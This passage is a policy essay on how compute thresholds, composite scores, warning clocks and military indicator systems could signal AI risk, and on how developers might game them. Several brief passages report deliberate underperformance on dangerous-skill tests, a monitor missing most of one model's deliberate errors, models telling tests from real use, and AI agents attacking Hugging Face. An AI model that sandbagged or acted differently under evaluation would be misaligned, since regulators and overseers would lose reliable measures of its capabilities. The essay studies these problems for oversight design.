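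Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure moves outside the range where it worked, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a storm stronger than it was built for. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. A cap on training compute could have this effect if developers reached the same capability by other means.

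Adversarial Goodhart involves people whose goals differ from the regulator's. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A developer that wants to avoid legal duties is in a similar position.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that pressure on a measure can be useless or harmful, depending on how common very large errors are. A compute threshold would be useless if developers only got better at accounting for their compute, and harmful if it pushed them towards training methods that regulators find harder to observe.

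### Compute thresholds in law

Training compute is the main AI indicator that already triggers regulation. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if the developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

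California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither threshold measures how likely a model is to cause the catastrophes the law is meant to prevent, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

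The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. The annex gives no weights, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. In effect, this is a composite index whose weights the Commission chooses case by case. Because there is no fixed cutoff, developers can't aim just below it, but they also can't be sure in advance whether a model qualifies.

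Even a numerical threshold depends on what counts toward it. The European Commission bases its enforcement on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), although they are not binding.

| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private training data with AI, including data later discarded | Yes |
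| Training models whose weights go into the new model | Yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the larger model that a distilled model learns from | No |
| Training reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

Developers make their own estimates, which in their best judgement should be accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 10^25.

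The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is 10^26 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP, which is 30 times lower in this example. A company can therefore avoid these duties by credibly estimating the original developer's compute.

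The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifications above the one-third threshold as exceptional, but smaller ones can also make a model much more capable. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77 percent, partly because o1 also used more computation to answer. The score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. The one-third threshold would not have applied in either case because the original developers made the improvements, but an outside company that did the same to an existing model would have stayed below it.

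### Drift and avoidance

When EU lawmakers drafted the Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more compute fairly reliably produced a more capable model. Epoch AI, in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, argues that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Reasoning training adds more capability per FLOP than further pretraining would. Distillation transfers what a larger model learned to a smaller one, whose compute total excludes the compute used to train the larger model. With a saving as large as DistilBERT's, a developer could distil a 10^26 FLOP model into one that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

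Synthetic data, which AI models generate for training other models, also makes training compute harder to count. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this data took compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU counts this compute if the data are private, but Epoch AI points out that developers now also use models to filter data and build training environments, and the compute for these uses is harder to account for. After training, tools such as web search and code editors make a model more capable without adding to the training compute total.

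Training compute can stop predicting capability without any developer intending to avoid the law. Developers distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they adopted reasoning training because it worked. Avoidance means choosing a method, or an accounting assumption, because of the threshold. One possible sign of avoidance is a cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP with few just above it, similar to the clusters of incomes that economists find just below tax thresholds. Unintended drift should appear across the whole range, including in models far from the threshold. Regulators need to distinguish the two because audits can expose false figures but can't repair an indicator that has stopped predicting capability.

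Changing the threshold also isn't simple. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the law. The Commission interprets the Act as covering the most advanced models at any given time, so its threshold should rise with the frontier. If compute grew fivefold a year, a threshold set at 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would have to be above 10^27 by 2026. If a law is instead aimed at a fixed level of dangerous skill, its threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. At Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold efficiency growth a year, a skill that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about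 5 × 10^22 in 2026. That is below even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. The efficiency estimate is very uncertain, but no single threshold can serve both purposes for long.

### How developers could influence each design

Developers usually want high scores because customers compare them, but if high scores trigger regulation, developers also have a reason to want low ones. Deliberately doing poorly on a public coding benchmark would lose them sales, which weakens that incentive, but a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge would do them almost no harm.

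A separate trigger on a dangerous skill is the easiest to avoid. If a model scores 72 on a hacking test with a threshold of 70, the developer only has to lower that score by 3 points and can leave everything else alone. A rule that triggers when any one of many tests crosses its threshold is harder to avoid if the model is above several thresholds, because the developer has to lower every one of those scores. If the rule requires three of ten tests to cross their thresholds, a developer whose model crosses exactly three can avoid regulation by lowering one score below its threshold.

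A composite is supposed to be safer because a developer would have to change many parts to avoid the alarm. This is only partly true of an ordinary average, where a low score on one test can offset high scores on others. If a model averages 72 on ten tests and the alarm is set at 70, the developer could avoid it by lowering every score by a little over 2 points, or by lowering one unimportant score by 21 and keeping the dangerous skill at full strength. A sudden 21-point drop would be easy to notice, however. Developers could also lobby over the weights or the choice of new benchmarks. Anterola and colleagues caution that new benchmarks, the harness and the amount of inference compute might affect the results.

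An alarm based on the speed of progress has another weakness, because a developer can avoid triggering it by delaying a release. Under the five-times rule, with a baseline of 15 points a year, a 20-point gain after 91 days triggers the alarm because it equals 80 points a year. If the developer waits one more week, the rate falls to just under 75 and the alarm stays off. Avoiding the alarm after a 40-point gain would require a delay of about three and a half months, which would hurt the company commercially but give it more time to use the model privately for research. Anterola and colleagues prefer to count from the date a model becomes available inside the company, and they suggest external audits if companies start delaying releases.

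Frequent releases cause the opposite problem. The rule then has to skip the latest predecessor and use an older model, which can make a recent surge look smaller. Claude Mythos Preview's ratio was 2.66 against Opus 4.5, the model the rule selects, but 3.29 against the more recent Opus 4.6.

A divergence test depends on the developer's own compute figures, and overstating compute makes a jump in capability look less surprising. With Ho and colleagues' equation, a 30 percent overstatement would hide only about 15 percent of an ordinary year's efficiency gain. Hiding a doubling in the pace of efficiency growth would take a sixfold overstatement, which an auditor should be able to detect fairly easily. Counting rules are a bigger danger, because including or excluding the larger model from which a smaller one was distilled can change the total by far more than a factor of six.

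A compute threshold and a divergence test give developers opposite incentives to misreport compute. A developer that understates its compute to stay below 10^25 FLOP makes its efficiency gains look suspiciously large, while one that overstates its compute to hide a divergence moves closer to the threshold. Regulators could use this by requiring developers to report a single compute figure, under one set of counting rules, for both.

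Models may also distort the results. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their behaviour from tests of their capability, often because the setting looks fake.

### Making the rules harder to game

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses four defences: secrecy, randomization, diversification, and choosing the exact measure afterwards. Hidden test questions are the most familiar form of secrecy. They prevent developers from training on the answers, but a developer that can submit many versions may pick one that scored well by luck. The tester should therefore limit attempts and publish every result. Secrecy also does little against deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate errors, and hiding the questions would not have changed that.

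Rotating the tests makes them harder to target. For example, a regulator could keep 20 tests and draw five at random each time. A developer that had learned to lower its score by 30 points on five of the tests would lower its average by 30 points if the regulator always used those five, but by only 7.5 points, on average, if the regulator drew at random. The drawback is that random draws add noise. If a model's scores typically vary by 20 points from test to test, the draw alone would shift its average by about 8 points. The regulator would have to adjust for difficulty, as the ECI does, before comparing one year with the next.

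A measure chosen afterwards would be the hardest to game, but it is a poor basis for legal duties because companies need to know the rules in advance. The Annex XIII criteria are a compromise, since the Act lists them but leaves their weighting until the Commission examines a model.

Auditors with access to internal data could address the weaknesses that hidden tests leave, including false release dates and compute figures. The Commission's guidelines give two ways to estimate training compute, and an auditor could compare them:

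compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed used

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For 10,000 chips running for 60 days at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the first formula gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The second gives a reasonably close 1.8 × 10^25 for a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the developer claimed it used only 5 trillion tokens, the second estimate would fall to 6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, but the chip records would show more than three times as much. The second formula works only for some model designs, and neither formula shows how much compute the developer used on a larger model for distillation.

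Access for outside evaluators is the harder problem. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that a company can grant it but still withhold much of the evidence from the public. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators across the industry. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei wanted had been European law since August 2025. The European Commission accepts that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators may initially use inconsistent methods.

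The remaining defence is to have a crossing trigger a review instead of an automatic penalty, so that developers have less to lose by crossing. The EU partly does this. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason. Passing the threshold is not an offence, but failing to report it can bring a fine, so the penalty encourages honest reporting. The duties still apply during the review, so developers still have some reason to stay below the threshold. Suspending the duties would weaken that incentive, but it would also let a developer release a dangerous model while officials were still reviewing its arguments.

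I think compute works best as the trigger for such a review. Epoch AI notes that developers allocate it before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies. The trigger only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, and separate tests of dangerous skills can then determine which safeguards each model needs. Composite scores and gaps would be more useful as grounds for auditing a company than as legal thresholds, because developers would have less incentive to distort them.

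## Single numbers for the public and for policymakers

The main argument for a single headline number is that a public warning helps only if people notice it and know what to do next, whereas a legal threshold takes effect even if the public hasn't heard of it. A minister can follow one number between meetings and a newspaper can print it on the front page, but a covariance matrix is too complex for either use. A number with a long history also makes news easily, because everyone understands "the worst reading ever".

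The two best-known numbers of this kind that cover AI are clocks. They reflect the judgement of expert panels, unlike computed scores such as the ECI or the one Soviet intelligence used in the 1980s to warn of a nuclear attack.

### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a Chicago nonprofit founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Midnight stands for a global catastrophe caused by human technology. The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the time until he died in 1973. According to Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock?*, the organisation's leadership then took over, and its Science and Security Board, a panel of experts on nuclear weapons, climate and technology, has set the time since 2008.

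According to CNN (2018), the board meets in June and November and asks whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than a year ago, and than in the 70-odd years before that. It also consults a Board of Sponsors, which now includes eight Nobel laureates, and announces any change in January. The board does not use a formula to set the time. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that many members work with data in their own research, but that the time itself is a judgement.

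The Doomsday Clock started at seven minutes to midnight. It was furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a major arms treaty. Since then the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has moved it towards midnight twelve times and away only once, in 2010. In January 2026 it moved from 89 seconds to 85, the closest it has ever been. The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026) gives the same setting in September.

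AI is one of several reasons for the latest move of the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) cites AI-designed pathogens, military use of AI, disinformation, and the US government's decision to revoke an executive order on AI safety. It asks the United States, Russia and China to discuss limits on AI in their armed forces, especially in nuclear command. The Bulletin's longer companion text, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), warns that heavy reliance on opaque AI systems could be dangerous even if a human always makes the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

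The statement therefore treats AI mostly as something that makes older dangers worse. Neither text discusses AI speeding up its own development. Nobody outside the board can tell how many of the four seconds were due to AI, and a reader who knew only the number could not tell which dangers, such as nuclear weapons or climate change, had worsened that year.

### The AI Safety Clock

IMD, a business school in Lausanne, launched its AI Safety Clock in September 2024. Midnight is when "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning very capable AI that acts without human oversight, becomes dangerous to humanity. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* describes a dashboard that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. Staff supplement this with their own research and expert opinion. They assess AI's sophistication (how well it reasons), autonomy (how far it acts without people) and execution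 (what it can do in the physical world), and also consider regulation.

IMD gives no weights and no rule for turning this material into minutes, so the clock's setting is a judgement informed by computed inputs. The settings below come from IMD (2025) and IMD (2026), and the figures in the last column are calculated by division.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Move | Minutes per month since the last setting |
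| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | 29 | | |
| December 2024 | 26 | 3 | 1.0 |
| February 2025 | 24 | 2 | 1.0 |
| September 2025 | 20 | 4 | 0.6 |
| March 2026 | 18 | 2 | 0.3 |

The clock's September 2025 move was its biggest yet, and IMD wrote of an accelerating pace of risk when announcing it. But the move covered almost seven months, and the clock had moved more slowly per month than before. It slowed again over the following half-year. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability scores were rising nearly twice as fast as before over much the same period. Risk and capability are different, so their trends needn't match, but someone who applied a rate rule to the clock would have concluded that the danger was growing more slowly.

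The March 2026 move also shows how a judgement can hide factors that offset each other. IMD cites four leading models released in 25 days, the spread of AI agents in business, and military pressure on AI companies to drop safeguards. It also cites the start of enforcement of the EU's AI Act, which presumably made the move smaller. The clock moved two minutes forward, and there is no way to know whether it would have moved three without the Act.

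In the same article, IMD expects the clock's next move to depend on whether AI crosses certain thresholds, such as models coordinating with other AI systems. OpenAI's agents did this in July when they attacked Hugging Face, but the clock was still at 18 minutes in early September. IMD may not have held its next review yet, since the gaps between settings run from two to seven months, but the clock is too slow to warn of anything sudden. The Doomsday Clock has the same problem. The Bulletin can move it at any time, yet after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Bulletin waited until the following January to move it. Bronson told The Walrus that the board had already taken the rising tension into account.

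### What critics object to

A minute on these clocks has no fixed meaning. Michael Wade, who directs the IMD project, wrote when the clock stood at 29 minutes that the world was "about halfway there" (Wade, in *I Launched the AI Safety Clock*), which suggests a scale of one hour. On the Doomsday Clock, 17 minutes was the safest reading in nearly 80 years, whereas 18 minutes is the most dangerous reading IMD has given. And a second on the Doomsday Clock doesn't mean the same thing from one decade to the next:

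| Move towards midnight | Size | Share of the remaining time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1949, first Soviet atomic test | 240 seconds | 57% |
| 1953, hydrogen bombs | 60 seconds | 33% |
| 2020 | 20 seconds | 17% |
| 2023, war in Ukraine | 10 seconds | 10% |
| 2025 | 1 second | 1.1% |
| 2026 | 4 seconds | 4.5% |

The clock's moves have shrunk even as a proportion of the time left. The board has only 85 seconds left to represent any further disaster. The Independent's *Doomsday clock time* quotes the Bulletin's explanation for 2025 that, so close to midnight, even one second should count as a sign of extreme danger. Readers need to know this in advance, because a one-second change looks like no change.

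Nobody can test either clock against outcomes, since neither catastrophe has happened. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, perhaps the closest the world has come to nuclear war, is the nearest thing to a test of the Doomsday Clock. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight before and during the crisis, and it next moved in 1963, when it was set back five minutes. The psychologist Steven Pinker has pointed out that the clock was further from midnight in 1962 than in the much calmer 2007.

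Critics also doubt that a clock's hands can easily go back. IMD's clock has never moved back. An organisation that moves its clock back risks being blamed if something then goes wrong, and it gets less attention for good news. If the hands only ever advance, people get used to the warnings. The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* reports the complaint that repeated warnings of annihilation could turn the Bulletin into the boy who cried wolf. In *Doomsday Clock 2026* (Rogers, 2026), the climate scientist Michael Mann objects that the clock mixes risks with different characteristics and timescales, though he still considers it an important rhetorical device.

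The Bulletin replies that critics misunderstand the clock's purpose, which, as Rogers reports, is to start conversations about hard subjects rather than to measure the threat definitively. In 1949 the editors told readers that they did not expect bombs to fall within a month or a year, according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Rabinowitch later explained that the clock reflects basic changes in a continuous danger and ignores the ups and downs of a crisis. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's current president, told an audience in Seoul that the remaining time is "a lifeline, a ladder, a way out" (The Korea Times).

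This answers the complaint about Cuba fairly well, but a clock that doesn't respond to crises has no alarm rule in the sense used for the other designs, and an official can't use it to decide when to act. It can only be judged on whether it holds people's attention and whether that attention has any effect.

### Whether anyone acts on them

The clocks get attention. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, cited the Doomsday Clock at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021, and anti-nuclear campaigners in Japan use it. But this doesn't show that the clocks change policy, because a politician who quotes a number may have already decided on the policy. A correlation between the Doomsday Clock and arms control wouldn't show it either, because the Bulletin moves the hands back when governments sign treaties.

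The US terrorism alert scale provides better evidence, because its level changed often enough for researchers to study what followed. The government introduced the scale in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, with five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Officials chose the level by judgement, from intelligence they mostly couldn't publish.

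The economists Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok (2005) compared daily crime in Washington, DC, with the terror alert level over 506 days, during which the level rose to orange and fell back four times. The city's police put more officers on the streets on orange days, and there were about seven fewer crimes a day, a drop of 6.6 percent. The drop remained after Klick and Tabarrok allowed for the number of people using the underground, so a fall in tourism probably doesn't explain it. The study wasn't about terrorism, and it covers only one city. But it shows that a single alert level changed what the police did, because they had a plan for orange days.

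The sociologist Robb Willer (2004) compared 131 Gallup polls from 2001 to 2004 with 26 government warnings of terrorism, not all of them colour changes. Approval of President George W. Bush rose by an average of about 2.75 points after a warning, though other events in the same weeks could account for some of that. The study doesn't show that anyone issued a warning for political gain, but the rise in approval helps explain why people might suspect it. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later wrote that colleagues had pressed him to raise the threat level just before the 2004 election and that he had wondered about their motives.

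### Why the colours went

The national level never fell to blue or green, the lowest two of the five colours. After 2003 officials mostly changed the level for particular places or industries. In August 2006 they briefly set it to red for flights from Britain and to orange for other flights. Aviation then stayed at orange for more than four years, until the system ended in 2011.

A task force that reviewed the system for the government in 2009 found that it worked reasonably well for police forces, companies and other institutions, but badly for the public, who had lost confidence in it. People couldn't tell from the colour what the threat was, where it applied or what to do about it. Officials also found the level much easier to raise than to lower. The task force's members disagreed about whether to keep the colours, but they wanted more specific warnings and a firm habit of returning to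 a lower baseline.

The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, has no permanent level. Officials issue alerts about particular threats, which they label "elevated" or "imminent". Each alert lists who is at risk, what they can do, and when it expires. Alerts end unless officials decide to extend them, which removes the difficulty of standing down. But the new system produced too few warnings. By December 2015 the government had not issued a single alert, and it added a milder notice, the bulletin, for dangers below the threshold.

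A permanent scale doesn't have to stay at one level, however. Britain has published a national terrorism threat level since 2006, also with five steps, and has lowered it several times. Each step has a stated meaning, such as "substantial" for a likely attack and "severe" for a highly likely one, so officials can check whether the description still fits. The clocks don't define particular times in this way, although Wade has come closer by dividing the risk from uncontrolled AI into four phases, from low to critical, as InfoKomputer reports.

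Evidence on habituation is consistent with the American experience. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that a rise of one standard deviation in the local false alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. Tornado warnings end within an hour, while the Doomsday Clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight has no fixed end.

### Keeping the number and showing the disagreement

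The simplest addition to a headline number is the spread of opinion behind it. Suppose seven experts each set an AI clock, and the median is 18 minutes. Answers ranging from 16 to 20 would show broad agreement, but the median could also be 18 with answers ranging from 5 to 40. That would be a serious dispute, and a minister ought to hear from the experts at both ends. IMD itself argues that combining assessments works better when the assessors work independently, so it could ask for separate settings and publish them all.

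A computed index could be published with the component that has moved furthest from its trend and a count of the thresholds crossed. A notice might read: "General capability: normal pace. Computer security: three times normal pace. Thresholds crossed: one of three." This fits in a headline or a text message, and it would have shown the jump in hacking skill in spring 2026 that did not show up in the general score. The notice could also include an expiry date and a named action, such as updating hospital software within two weeks, both of which the terror colours lacked.

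Some officials may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They showed some participants a single figure, for example for unemployment or migration, and others the same figure with a range. The range made people see the figure as less certain but only slightly reduced their trust in it and in its source. A vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. The experiments used ordinary statistics, so the result may not fully apply to warnings of catastrophe.

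A direct trial would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give civil servants and journalists a series of invented AI reports, some showing a broad acceleration, some a leap in one dangerous skill and some a faulty benchmark. One group would see only a headline number, a second the number with the experts' spread, and a third the number with its components. Researchers would compare how often each group chose the right response, such as a general review, a restriction on one use or an audit of the test. Detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 percent correct would take about 390 people in each group. The trial should run for several months and include many false alarms, because people may come to ignore a format that worked at first.

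## Conflicting indicators in military warning

The indicators that intelligence services use to warn of surprise attacks often conflict too. An army gathering at a border may be about to invade, or it may be holding an exercise or trying to frighten its neighbour. National Intelligence University (2024), a monograph from the US college for intelligence officers, describes warning as guarding a nation against surprise by telling its leaders about threats in time to respond.

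### Grabo's method

Cynthia Grabo specialised in warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), shortened from a textbook she wrote for intelligence analysts in the early 1970s, explains how analysts used indicator lists. A list sets out the steps a country would probably take before starting a war, such as calling up reservists. Analysts compile it from military logic, the country's doctrine and, where possible, its behaviour in a recent crisis. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 led to several refinements.

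Analysts once sorted the steps by how long before an attack each should occur, but this proved misleading. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been ready at the border since early May. In Hungary in 1956, by contrast, Soviet forces made all their preparations within days.

Grabo warns that ticking off items on a list "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the steps on a long list, and intelligence services detect only some of those. If a country takes 30 of 100 listed steps and analysts detect ten, the count looks low even though war is coming.

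Grabo recommends asking how rare each sign is, including in past crises that ended peacefully. Manoeuvres happen every year, but a country almost never mobilises completely or hands nuclear weapons to field commanders unless it expects to fight. She gives no formula, but Bayes' theorem expresses the idea:

new odds of war = old odds × (chance of the sign if war is coming / chance of the sign if it is not)

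If analysts see manoeuvres before 90 percent of wars and in 60 percent of peaceful periods, seeing them multiplies the odds of war by 1.5. If a rarer sign appears before 30 percent of wars but in only 0.3 percent of peaceful periods, seeing it multiplies the odds by 100. The table starts from a 1 percent chance of war.

| What analysts see | Chance of war |
| --- | --- |
| One ordinary sign | 1.5% |
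| Ten ordinary signs, all from the same exercise | 1.5% |
| Ten independent ordinary signs | 37% |
| One rare sign | 50% |

A k-of-n vote would count the rare sign as a single crossing, and an average would dilute it.

Grabo also distinguishes a true negative, a step the country has not taken, from a lack of information. If analysts see no manoeuvres and would certainly have noticed any, the odds of war fall to a quarter of what they were. If they had only a one in ten chance of noticing, the odds fall by 3 percent.

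It is hard to say how well the method worked. According to Grabo's introduction, it forecast North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950, but according to a later chapter, US intelligence was not alert even to the possibility. In 1961, analysts studied the available signs carefully and expected East Germany to close its border with Berlin, but it closed the border between East and West Berlin instead.

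### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the standard account of why warnings fail. She distinguished signals, which are evidence of a particular danger, from noise, which is irrelevant or misleading evidence. American officials had many signals before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, including a decoded request from Tokyo for the exact positions of ships in the harbour. But Tokyo also wanted information about other ports, and much of the other evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, so the important signals were easy to pick out only afterwards.

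Collecting more information adds noise as well as signals, so analysts rely on their expectations to decide what matters. When those expectations are wrong, analysts can dismiss real warnings, as Israel's did in 1973.

### October 1973

In early October 1973, Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal and Syrian troops on the Golan Heights. Egypt said it was holding an exercise, and its troop movements fit that explanation about as well as they fit an attack. Then, on the night of 4 October, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries, which an exercise didn't explain.

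Israeli military intelligence relied on an assumption, known in Israel as the Concept, that Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft or missiles to counter Israel's air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Analysts considered other reasons for the Soviet evacuation, such as a quarrel with the host countries. On 5 October, the agency reported that the Egyptian deployment in itself looked like preparation for an attack, but it still rated war unlikely because it believed Egypt's view of the military balance had not changed. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon.

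The Concept was based on good intelligence about Egyptian thinking, and events in May 1973 had seemed to confirm it, when similar signs led Israel to call up some reservists but no attack came. However, the historian Uri Bar-Joseph has shown that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had dropped the aircraft condition in late 1972.

Grabo identifies a second mistake. She asks five questions about a possible attacker:

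1. Are its leaders committed to the goal?
2. Could force achieve the goal, at least in part?
3. Does the country have the military strength?
4. Have its other options run out?
5. Is the risk tolerable?

For Egypt, Israeli analysts could answer yes to all but the third and fifth questions. They were right that Egypt couldn't defeat Israel, although they wrongly thought it couldn't even cross the canal. But Sadat expected even a military failure to get him the political result he wanted, so he didn't need the strength the analysts were looking for.

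American analysts made much the same error. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes the US intelligence community's own review, which called its analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

Egypt had also held repeated exercises, which made troop movements a weaker sign of war. It had less control over what Moscow did with Soviet families, so the evacuation was harder to disguise. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed the analysts' persistent belief in the Concept and wanted other agencies to produce their own assessments. Analysts could also agree in advance which events would suspend a favoured assumption, to make those events harder to explain away.

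### RYAN's single score

The Soviet Union tried to reduce the role of human judgement with RYAN, a programme named after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It consisted of a computer model that the KGB developed in the 1970s and a worldwide search, begun in 1981, for signs of an American attack.

The fullest official account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data, chosen from factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. It expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

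| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The panel's report also contains a claim that a Soviet attack would follow within weeks. But the panel found no link between the model and Soviet war plans, and it could not tell how much the score influenced the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership. It suspected that a numerical model appealed to leaders who had mostly trained as engineers.

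The score was a ratio, so a fall from 60 to 45 could mean that Soviet power had shrunk by a quarter or that American power had grown by a third. Neither change would show that the United States planned to attack. The KGB treated the score as a forecast of war because it assumed that a large enough advantage would tempt the Americans to strike first. The Israeli assumption at least appeared in written assessments, where readers could challenge it, but a Politburo member who saw only the score could easily have missed the KGB's assumption.

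*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents East German intelligence files that include a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators. These covered politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy, and included activity in the White House car park. East Germany's intelligence service reported that it could at least partly monitor 226 of them.

From February 1983, KGB officers in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. According to the Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the officers in London who worked on RYAN didn't believe that an attack was imminent, but they sent whatever matched the list. Moscow praised one report that described a local blood drive, which was included because it might be a preparation for war. Another report, sent as a top-priority telegram, repeated a British newspaper's account of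 a cruise missile exercise. KGB field reports usually didn't name their sources, so a newspaper story could look like independent confirmation of itself. Alarm in Moscow led to more requests, which led to more alarming reports.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and its allies flew more than 36 intelligence missions to watch it. Soviet air forces in the region suspended other flights for a week, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The alert ended by 11 November. The Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried, although US intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

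Historians disagree about how close war was. CIA (1997), a study of the Soviet alert, concludes that Soviet fears were probably genuine. But *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) finds that RYAN was far from operational during the Able Archer 83 exercise and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. Schaefer and colleagues partly support this. The KGB created a special RYAN division only in July 1984, and East Germany began systematic collection in 1985. No RYAN report from November 1983 has come to light. The exercise's dates have also caused confusion. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses a declassified US Air Force report to correct one historian's version.

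These accounts conflict less if we separate the two parts of RYAN. The KGB could have calculated a score and asked its officers for alarming news before it had a working system to analyse the answers. There is little evidence that the score brought the world close to war in 1983. The military precautions show that Soviet commanders took the exercise seriously, but they could have feared an attack or simply been careful.

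The people running RYAN themselves worried about false alarms. In August 1984, a senior KGB officer told his East German counterpart that they had to avoid being deceived by faulty indicators. The monthly reports still continued until at least April 1989, by which time relations with the United States had greatly improved.

### Weighing the less likely explanation

American analysts had conflicting indicators of their own. Soviet leaders spoke of war and their forces took unusual precautions, but this could have been propaganda, the result of a power struggle in Moscow or genuine fear. In May and August 1984, US intelligence told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of war. The Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the evidence did not justify such confidence. It recommended rating each explanation separately on how likely it was and how much harm would follow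 from wrongly rejecting it.

Suppose analysts assign a probability of 60 percent to propaganda, 30 percent to a power struggle and 10 percent to genuine fear, and wrongly rejecting these explanations would cause 1, 2 and 100 units of harm respectively. The expected harm from rejecting an explanation is then 0.6 for each of the first two and 10 for genuine fear. Analysts could therefore believe that genuine fear was the least likely explanation and still advise NATO to make its exercises less alarming.

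### Whether better design can prevent failure

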